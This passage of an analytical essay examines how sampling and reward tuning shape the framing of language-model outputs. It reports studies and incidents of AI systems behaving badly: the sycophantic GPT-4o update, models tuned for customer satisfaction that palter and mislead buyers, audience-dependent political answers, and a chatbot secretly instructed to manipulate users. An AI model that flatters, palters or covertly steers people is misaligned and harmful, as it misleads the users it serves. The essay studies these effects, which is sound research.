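The argument is also less secure for the disease problem, where people compare two options. Sher and McKenzie gave participants the numbers of both lives saved and deaths, then asked which programme they preferred. Participants then described the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member initially thought both preferences equally likely, hearing the certain option described this way would raise the probability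 that the speaker preferred it from 50% to about 63%.

However, participants usually described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original disease problem did not. Sher and McKenzie present these results as preliminary and say they don't know whether leaked information is important in such problems.

A speaker's choice of label can leak information whether or not the speaker intends it to. The label is evidence because speakers choose it more often in some circumstances than in others, and the hearer can use this evidence without recognising any intention to inform him. In this respect, a label is more like Grice's example of spots that mean measles than like telling someone something, although a label only makes a conclusion more likely.

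### Framing out of habit

Much everyday framing involves little or no deliberation. Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira studied speakers who could see objects that their listeners could not. Speakers sometimes called a triangle "small" because they could see a larger one, even though the adjective did not help a listener who could see only one triangle. The adjective could also reveal that the larger triangle existed.

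Trained speakers also depart from set wording, apparently without planning to. Emergency operators in Perth, Australia, were supposed to say, "Tell me exactly what happened." In a study of nearly 200 calls described by Flusberg and colleagues, they instead said "Tell me what's happened" about 60% of the time, and they appear not to have meant to change the answer. Callers who heard the scripted question spoke for 18 seconds on average, often starting with the events that led up to the call. Those who heard the altered question spoke for 9 seconds, and the ambulance left sooner. The study did not assign the wordings at random, so the altered question may not account for the whole difference.

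In organisations, the person who writes a sentence may not have chosen its frame. A newspaper's house style can require reporters to use one term for people who live in a country without authorisation. Researchers have found that Americans express colder attitudes towards "illegal immigrants" than towards "undocumented immigrants". An editor may have considered this difference when writing the style guide, but a reporter who follows it years later may have no view on the term.

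News routines have a similar effect. *Framing Theory*, a journalism textbook page, points out that even filming an event involves choosing where to put the camera, and that reporters have to connect facts as well as collect them. Entman argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still give a one-sided impression. For example, they may quote a policy's opponents but keep the policy's definition of the problem. Skilled politicians and publicists can take advantage of this, so an article may serve a politician's purpose even though the journalist was only trying to report the news.

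### Does selecting require an intention?

One can read Entman's definition as requiring an intention, so that a text has a frame because somebody framed it. "Select" and "promote" usually describe things people do for a purpose. Entman also mentions the communicator's "framing intention" and describes politicians competing to get their own frames into the news. *Framing public life* observes that "frame" is both a verb and a noun, which suggests an active process as well as its result.

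But Entman also wrote that communicators make framing judgements consciously or unconsciously, guided by the ideas that organise their beliefs. He thought researchers could find frames in a text by checking which keywords, stock phrases, images and sources were present or absent. On this interpretation, a text promotes a view if its content tends to lead readers to that view, regardless of what anyone wanted. "Select" can also describe a process without a purpose of its own, as when a sieve selects stones by size. Flusberg and colleagues explicitly count as frames the messages that people produce spontaneously, without considering what they convey.

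Entman's reference to unconscious judgements suggests that he didn't require a deliberate plan to influence readers. A reporter who uses a label without ever considering another has not settled on it in the way that Bratman's account of intention requires. But an unconscious judgement is still made by someone with beliefs about the subject, so Entman's remark doesn't show that a text could have a frame if nobody with such beliefs had produced it.

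His method of finding frames in texts does allow for that possibility. Anyone who reads the coverage before the Gulf War can check whether it mentions negotiation. Finding out whether an editor decided to leave it out would require investigating how the newspaper produced the articles.

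## How training and sampling decide what a model says

We can trace a chatbot's wording back to the random draw that produced it, and to the training that set the probabilities for that draw. This is the equivalent of investigating how a newspaper produced its articles.

### From a question to a word

Suppose the patient types a question about the risks of his operation. The program gives the model his question and any standing instructions from the developer, and the model calculates a score for every possible next token. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the program uses them to draw one token at random.

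A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature widens the differences between tokens and a high one narrows them. If the only two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. At zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score. An engineer can therefore change how often a chatbot uses a wording without altering the model.

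Two patients may ask a model the same question and get differently worded answers. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that this isn't evidence of different hidden choices inside the model. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines the score for each possible next token. The program then picks a token. If the two conversations were identical up to that point, so was the model's state, and the difference came from the random draw. Always taking the top-scoring token doesn't add a choice by the model either, since the program is only applying a fixed rule to the scores.

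Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a chatbot to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". If the temperature is zero up to this point, every run reaches the same state. The user then raises the temperature and asks which number the chatbot chose. The answers may vary between runs, even though the chatbot cannot have chosen different numbers earlier, because the runs were identical until then. Similarly, when a patient asks the chatbot why it quoted the survival rate, his question becomes part of the text, and the reply may give a reason that played no part in producing the original wording.

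The wording is still not an accident, because its probability is a property of the model. If a model gives the survival wording a probability of 97%, nearly every patient will read it. Shkolnikov therefore recommends looking at the scores, since a draw can occasionally produce a false answer even when the model gives the true one a much higher probability.

### How an early word commits the rest

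In the sentence about the operation, the choice of number sets the frame before "survive" or "die" appears. After "Of every 100 people who have this operation,", the next token might be "90" or "10". If the program draws "90", a model that has the figures right will almost certainly continue with "survive". If it draws "10", the model will almost certainly continue with "die".

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call such points forking tokens. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer a question, then went through the answer token by token, substituted other tokens the model had given a fairly high probability, and generated many new endings from each. In their illustration, a model asked to name the British head of state may first write that the current year is 2021 or 2024, and then name Queen Elizabeth or King Charles accordingly.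 In one real case, the correct name was the most likely final answer until one token, about 34 tokens into the response, after which nearly all the endings gave the same wrong name. Some forks occurred at punctuation marks.

Bigelow and his co-authors thought forks in such unexpected places might mean that models settle the outcome as they go along, without planning it. But a later paper, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), reports that in tasks with a small set of possible answers, the answer a model favoured was often stable 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared in the text.

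A fork can also decide which facts an answer includes. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three arithmetic problems that a small Llama model got wrong. In one, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and its solution left out the birthday host. When the researchers weakened the model's general leaning towards common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, and the solution included the host. The model had already ranked the better word second or third. The three problems were chosen as illustrations, and the paper does not claim they prove that the single token caused the omission.

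The effect can carry over from one answer to the next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 models with pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own first answer and measured how the probabilities for the second answer changed. Because the two conversations differed in exactly one token, that token must have caused the change, whose size and direction depended on the pair of questions. When he removed one pattern from each model's internal activity, at most 17% of the effect remained. The models answered in single words, mostly in the role of a survey respondent, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a long medical answer.

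### What pretraining copies

In pretraining, developers score the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that the author actually wrote. Suppose that in a certain kind of passage, writers used "survive" 80 times and "die" 20 times. If the model gives "survive" a probability of p and "die" the rest, its total score on these passages is

80 × log(p) + 20 × log(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.8. The best-scoring model is therefore one that uses each word as often as the writers did in those circumstances.

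This applies to false and undesirable text too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. Developers want a model to be aware of the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that a model can learn to manipulate people from manipulative writing in its training data, even though its designers never wanted it to.

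The same reasoning applies to frames. If doctors tend to write "survive" when an operation's survival rate is better than they expected, a model fitted to their writing should tend to do the same, as long as something in the conversation, such as the operation's name, indicates which kind of case it is. The patient could then draw roughly the same conclusion from the chatbot's label as from a doctor's, although the chatbot need not have expected anything. But the model also learns from advertisements, and from leaflets by people who always write "survive". Only a comparison of human and model wording for the same operations could show how much of the doctors' pattern the model reproduces.

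### Tuning on rewards

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers before they tune it on rewards. In the usual kind of reward model, which Rafailov and his colleagues set out, each answer gets a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If two answers have equal rewards, raters should prefer each one half the time. If one answer's reward is 1 point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time.

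Developers then adjust the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new model's answers. Developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily training penalizes this movement. They do this because the reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to the ones raters saw, and because without the penalty the model might give a few high-scoring answers over and over.

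The problem has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities for a given question add up to 1. Rearranging the quantity above gives a constant minus β times the model's divergence from this new distribution, so the quantity is largest when the model matches the distribution exactly. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had before tuning, and an answer that had no chance before tuning still has none.

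### What happens to "survive"

The earlier invented example of a hearer drawing conclusions from a doctor's choice of label shows how this formula can affect a frame. Suppose that after pretraining, the model, like the doctors, says "survive" 80% of the time when the survival rate is better than expected and 40% when it is worse. Raters like upbeat wording, so an answer with "survive" scores 1 point higher than the same answer with "die". Let β be 0.5.

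The formula multiplies the odds of "survive" by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 4:1 to about 30:1 when the rate is good, and from 2:3 to about 5:1 when it is poor.

| | Says "survive" when the rate is better than expected | Says "survive" when it is worse | Chance that the rate is better, given "survive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| After tuning | 97% | 83% | 54% |

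The last column assumes that the patient initially thought the two cases equally likely. After tuning, "survive" should hardly change his mind. Most of the information now comes from "die", which should lower his estimate of the chance of a better rate to about 16%, compared with 25% before tuning. But the model uses "die" in only about a tenth of its answers, down from two fifths. By the standard mathematical measure, the choice of word gives the patient about a third as much information as it did before.

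In this example, training has selected the frame for its effect on raters, and a 73% preference for cheerful answers was enough for this to happen. A patient who keeps treating the chatbot like a typical doctor will still move their estimate to 67%, which is too optimistic.

The patient's inference weakens because tuning rewards "survive" regardless of the facts. If "survive" earned the extra point only when the rate was better than expected, the model would say it 97% of the time in good cases and 40% in poor ones, and the patient's conclusion would strengthen slightly, to 71%. The effect also depends on β. With β at 1, tuning would weaken the inference only to about 59%.

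*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of the result. Tuning makes a trait more common exactly when the original model's answers with the trait tend to have a higher weight, exp(reward / β), than those without it. (In the paper, β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so a higher value means stronger tuning.) The change is small where the original model almost always, or almost never, shows the trait. This is one reason "survive" gained 43 percentage points in the poor cases and only 17 in the good ones.

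They also tested actual reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The researchers then applied a reward model in another way, by producing several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. Agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. So a reward model can make answers more truthful or more sycophantic, depending on the question.

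Shapira and his colleagues suggest that raters might prefer agreement because an agreeing answer feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect tuning, which real training only approximates.

### Three things called selection

People use "select" for at least three parts of this process, and a claim about one can easily slide into a claim about another.

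At each step, the program chooses a token by drawing from the probabilities. As Shkolnikov argues, the draw is not a further decision by the model.

Content selection, as defined at the start, is a property of the finished text. If a chatbot's answer gives the 90 who survive surgery and leaves out the 34 who are alive after five years, it counts as selecting the first figure, even though the program may never have compared the two. The omission may have followed from a token sampled much earlier, as apparently happened in the birthday host example.

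Training selection changes the model's dispositions over a very large number of scored answers. It happens before the patient arrives and isn't tailored to him. It is the only one of the three that can explain why a disposition exists. For example, the raters' preference for upbeat answers might explain why the chatbot tends to say "survive", but a complete list of the tokens it drew would not.

Selection in training can also resemble intention, because it keeps a wording because of its effect. In the example, the model says "survive" more often because the word pleased raters. Carroll and his colleagues distinguish an incentive from an intent for this reason. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour increases its reward in training. They say it has an intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. The model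 in the example had an incentive in training to say "survive", and the calculation would come out the same whether or not the model plans anything. Whether such an incentive could be enough for manipulation is a separate dispute.

### What a reward model scores

Stone and Stojnić use the design of reward models to argue that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. On the usual accounts, a speaker who means something aims to express a particular proposition. A reward model scores a particular text in a particular conversation, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently score texts conveying one proposition above texts conveying another.

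They imagine a sycophantic chatbot and a user who asks, "Which is right: P or Q? I think it's P." If P is right, the chatbot answers "Yes, it's P". If Q is right, it answers "Yes, it's Q", which makes no sense as a reply to someone who said P. The chatbot prefers the word "yes", whatever the word would convey. The invented raters' preference for "survive" is of the same kind, because they give the extra point for the word and not for anything the patient is supposed to learn from it.

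They add that the scores reflect the combined preferences of many paid raters, not the attitudes of the person now using the chatbot. On Grice's analysis, a speaker must aim for the hearer to recognize the speaker's intention, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a reward model to score that.

This argument concerns only what the reward guarantees. A reward model might score true answers about Madrid above false ones very consistently. The reward model is also not normally running when the patient asks his question. Training with it has already changed the language model, which may have developed internal states that the reward did not specify. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt et al., 2021) warned that a system tuned on a badly specified objective simply does whatever the objective rewards. It also said that nobody yet knew how to define an AI system's intent mathematically.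 The reward shows which answers training favoured, but finding out how the model produces them would require examining the model itself.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update showed the effects of training selection in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

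OpenAI tunes its models on several reward signals at once. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

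An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 1 point and the thumbs signal raises it by 1 point. If the main signal has 60% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 40%, the answer's combined score falls by 0.2 points, and with β at 0.5 its odds fall by about a third. If the weights are reversed, its score rises by 0.2 points and its odds rise by about half.

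The update also got through OpenAI's checks. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Their response was weak evidence, because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that may have caused the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up ratings as a reward was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

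OpenAI says that nobody set out to make the model flatter people and that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. But the episode fits what Shapira and his colleagues would predict if users tend to reward agreement.

### Tuning in 2025 and 2026

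The procedure with paid raters and a separate reward model is now one of several. Some developers skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to people's comparisons, using the method Rafailov and his colleagues introduced. This method is designed to reach the same solution as the formula above, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that it uses the same kind of data. Raters who like upbeat wording would therefore have the same effect on the model.

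Written principles make more difference. A developer can write down how a model should behave and have another model score answers against the text. If the document required medical answers to give both the survival rate and the death rate, and the chatbot gave both, one could trace the wording back to somebody's decision, which would bring the chatbot closer to the hospital leaflet. The rule would still work through scores, though, and might compete with other signals, as the Model Spec's advice against sycophancy did in April 2025.

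Methods that learn only from comparisons cannot use rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a proof is valid, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this their main downside. Flattery doesn't change the result of a proof check. Shapira and his colleagues say that if a reward of this kind favours wrong answers, the developers have specified the check badly, whereas a learned reward that does so may be accurately reproducing what raters prefer. Rewards from automatic checks also weaken Stone and Stojnić's argument a little, because they do consistently favour one answer over another. But they help little with the patient's question, because "90% survive" and "10% die" are both true. A check for accuracy would give them the same score, so the choice between them would depend on pretraining and whatever other rewards the developers use.

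Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The program also produces this text one token at a time, which gives early words more opportunity to influence the answer. *Beyond the Opening* (2026), which studied models solving mathematics problems, found that the first token's influence on later predictions was concentrated at a small fraction of positions. The reasoning could also show readers a comparison of alternatives that does not appear in the answer. For example, a model might write that the patient sounds frightened and that it should give the survival rate first, though this written reason may not be what produced the wording.

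Stone and Stojnić doubt that reasoning helps to establish communicative intentions. They argue that it may make the output more coherent, but that the same reward model still influences which answer the system is likely to give. This seems right for a question like the patient's, where the reward depends on what people like to read. It is less accurate for a model tuned on checked proofs, where the score doesn't depend on raters' preferences.

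## Measured selection and framing in model outputs

If tuning pushed a model towards the word "survive", the slant would appear in its answers, and researchers could measure it without knowing how the model produced them. Such studies compare a model's text with its source, with what people wrote from the same source, or with the model's answer to a different user.

### What model summaries leave out

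Hospitals increasingly use language models to draft summaries of patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common fault in these drafts, according to evaluations, is now missing clinically important information. A doctor can check a doubtful statement against the record, but nothing in the draft shows that a fact is missing.

Every summary leaves out most of the record, so counting omissions requires a standard for what should be there. To set one, Lin and colleagues trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, so that it could predict which sentences from the notes a clinician would include. The program then lists the sentences that a clinician would probably include but a model's draft does not cover. An omission in this sense is a departure from what clinicians usually include. It could harm a patient,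 but it doesn't show that the model considered the fact and dropped it.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tried to detect omissions by altering the source. For example, if a report says that 34 of 100 patients are alive after five years, the method replaces 34 with other numbers, keeps the summary the same, and has a model calculate how probable the summary now is. That probability should fall if the summary includes the figure and change little if it doesn't. The method was tested on 80 matched pairs of summaries, in which one included a fact and the other omitted it. After adjustment for harmless rewording, it identified which was which only about 59% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

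### Slant in model summaries

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in about 22% of cases.

Few of these changes were switches between positive and negative, which occurred in at most 4% of any model's summaries. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. In the interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions. The researchers assumed but did not test that such changes would affect readers. The models were mostly small ones that are now old.

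In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 15,499 summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC articles with human-written summaries of the same articles. One article was about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The human summary reported only that finding, while a model's summary said that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

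Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the event through an identifiable interpretation. An expert then labelled 320 of the summaries to see how often the vote was wrong. The expert judged that 77.8% of the summaries the models had called framed were framed, as were 16.3% of those the models had called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals. For example, if the models called half of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate would be about 47%.

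Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed a larger share of summaries than human writers did. Human writers framed about 53% of political summaries, which nearly all the larger models exceeded, and 31% of health and science summaries, which many exceeded. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the expert checked only model-written summaries, and the vote's errors may differ on human-written ones.

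Models given extra training on the human-written BBC summaries framed less than versions without it. This suggests that a model's rate of framing depends partly on the writing it learned from. Like Entman's method, these tests identify the frames in a text but not what anyone wanted the text to do.

### Answers that change with the user

Unlike the hospital leaflet, a chatbot may answer different people differently. Researchers can test this by changing only what they tell it about the user.

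In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model, when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

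The researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the prompt included no introduction, the models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. When the models were asked to describe the likely user, 94% of their replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left-wing lean found in standard tests arises partly because models accommodate this imagined user. They add that a model's report about the user may not reflect what drives its answers.

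The models moved much further right than left, perhaps because they started near the left end of the scale. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left also moved furthest right for the conservative user, which they take as a sign of accommodation. But this is weak evidence, since there were only six models and those further left had more room to move.

A user's vocabulary can have a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in a term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven downloadable models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Changing the premise of a question, for example from pressure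 on public services to economic growth, had a larger average effect, though some of that effect may be a reasonable response to a different question.

People's choice of label can reveal their opinions, as Sher and McKenzie found, and these models' answers vary with what the label reveals. But models don't simply agree with the user. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes debates in which users of different political orientations defended the same conservative position. Models adopted it in 37.0% of cases when the user was on the left and 10.8% when the user was on the radical right. The users gave arguments typical of their own side, so the models may have been responding to the arguments rather than to the users' politics.

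These results show that a chatbot's answers, unlike the leaflet's text, can depend on the audience, but they don't show that the chatbot intends to please that audience. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which their study does not test: the training text may link certain terms with certain opinions, and tuning may reward agreement, as apparently happened in the GPT-4o update. Selection during training could produce either pattern without the model planning anything.

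### Paltering before and after tuning

Comparing a model with itself before and after tuning gives more direct evidence of what rewards do. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made this comparison with two small Llama models. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They looked for four habits:

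- **Empty rhetoric:** fluent language that adds no substance.
- **Weasel words:** vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say".
- **Paltering:** for example, praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- **Unverified claims:** confident assertions without evidence.

Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored each response against written criteria. Human raters barely agreed about the same categories, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. o3-mini matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of them agreed. Its scores are therefore more reliable for identifying obvious cases than for estimating exact rates.

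The paper's definition of paltering includes an intention to mislead, but the scoring model could not observe intentions. Liang and colleagues therefore attribute an "effective intent" to a system, based on the outcomes it prioritises. The scores record that a response appeared to mislead through true or partly true statements.

In the main experiment, a shopping assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that the product lacked it, or no information either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature, before and after tuning for immediate customer satisfaction.

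| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before tuning | Claimed it after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so without asking, the customer could have assumed a 33% chance that the assistant's information confirmed the feature. Before tuning, a positive claim raised that chance to about 73%. After tuning, it raised it to only 39%. This is the same effect as in the invented "survive" example.

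Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between this belief and the model's claims. It is 0 if the claims always match the belief or always contradict it, and 1 if the two are unrelated. Tuning raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. A tendency to say yes could produce this result, so the result does not show that the model planned to deceive anyone.

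All four habits became more common in the shopping scenarios, with paltering rising the most, by 57.8%. On two other sets of prompts, the increases were between about 4% and 10%. Paltering also became more harmful to customers. The estimated loss associated with it, based on how well their choices turned out, rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the tuned model's responses received the top satisfaction rating.

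When GPT-4o-mini was told to reason before answering, paltering rose by 11.5%. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% when it was told to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests.

The researchers tuned the Llama models for customers' immediate satisfaction, so the figures don't show how often current commercial chatbots palter. But they are strong evidence that rewarding a model for pleasing customers can make it mislead them, even if nobody asks it to.

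### Effects on readers

Measuring a slant in the text does not show that it persuades anyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion directly in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. In most cases, they talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them.

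The most persuasive strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. In general, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers assessed a sample to validate the results. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% did when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, compared with 78% otherwise. But telling a Llama model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people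 changed their minds.

In one of the methods, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately selected text for its effect on the listener. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it at each turn to choose the reply with the largest predicted change from at least 12 candidates. With two open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Scoring a change in belief is closer to Grice's first clause than scoring whether raters like a word. But the researchers set the aim of changing the belief, and a separate program chose among the replies the model wrote.

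In a second set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders who had good reasons to try hard. Most of these persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions, relative to a non-political conversation, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

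| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims they made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Humans and AI systems were both more persuasive when they made more claims. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI systems.

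The debaters certainly intended to persuade, but it is unclear whether the AI systems, which were instructed to persuade, intended anything. The number of claims largely predicts the effect for both, so the size of the effect can't show which persuaders had intentions.

The AI's advantage extended to charitable donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a non-political conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

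In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

### What readers infer

Participants in these experiments were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Readers may therefore have little idea whether to believe a confident, detailed reply, whoever wrote it.

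In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that theories in Grice's tradition rely on assumptions about human speakers that don't suit language models. He thinks a probabilistic approach suits the models better. The patient's use of Bayes' rule to interpret "survive" is a simple example of that approach.

Gvoždiak also cites research suggesting that people recognise AI as a machine but often perceive it through human-like features, such as its voice. If so, they may interpret its choice of words as they would a person's. His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how readers respond. Repeating Leong and colleagues' basketball experiment, but telling half the participants that a chatbot had written the description, would test this directly. If both groups made the same guess about a typical player, they would be treating the chatbot's label like a person's.

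In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief or decision. Participants in the control group moved an average of 15.30 points towards the belief on a 100-point scale. They also tended to agree that the chatbot had good intentions, with an average rating of 5.02.

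### Showing readers the tactics

The other participants used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, it warned them that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, it marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

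These participants moved only 3.30 points towards the harmful belief, 78% less than the control group. They rated the chatbot's good intentions 3.51 on average and considered its advice more biased. Even so, they confronted it about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed what it said in 28.4% and offered no resistance in 40.5%.

All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether similar warnings would turn people against honest advice. The ratings measure what people believed about the chatbot, not whether it had intentions. People who saw the warnings were right to suspect a hidden aim, but that aim came from the researchers' instructions.

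DISARM's interface took its tactic labels from the chatbot's plan rather than from its replies. Before each reply, the chatbot had to commit to at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. Smith and colleagues had tried labelling from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately on the same 100 replies, scoring between 0.352 and 0.486 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs, scoring between 0.010 and 0.106. Even when the chatbot had orders to manipulate, its finished text was a poor guide to the tactic it had planned.

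## Evidence for plans and intentions inside models

A finished reply reveals little about any plan behind it, so researchers looking for intentions in models use other evidence. They change the model's situation and see whether its behaviour changes, or they measure and alter its internal activity. Both methods need a definition of intention that doesn't assume a human mind.

### Definitions a machine could meet

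*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone who acts to achieve a result would not have acted if the action made no difference to that result. It represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as numerical values. Under its definition, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better.

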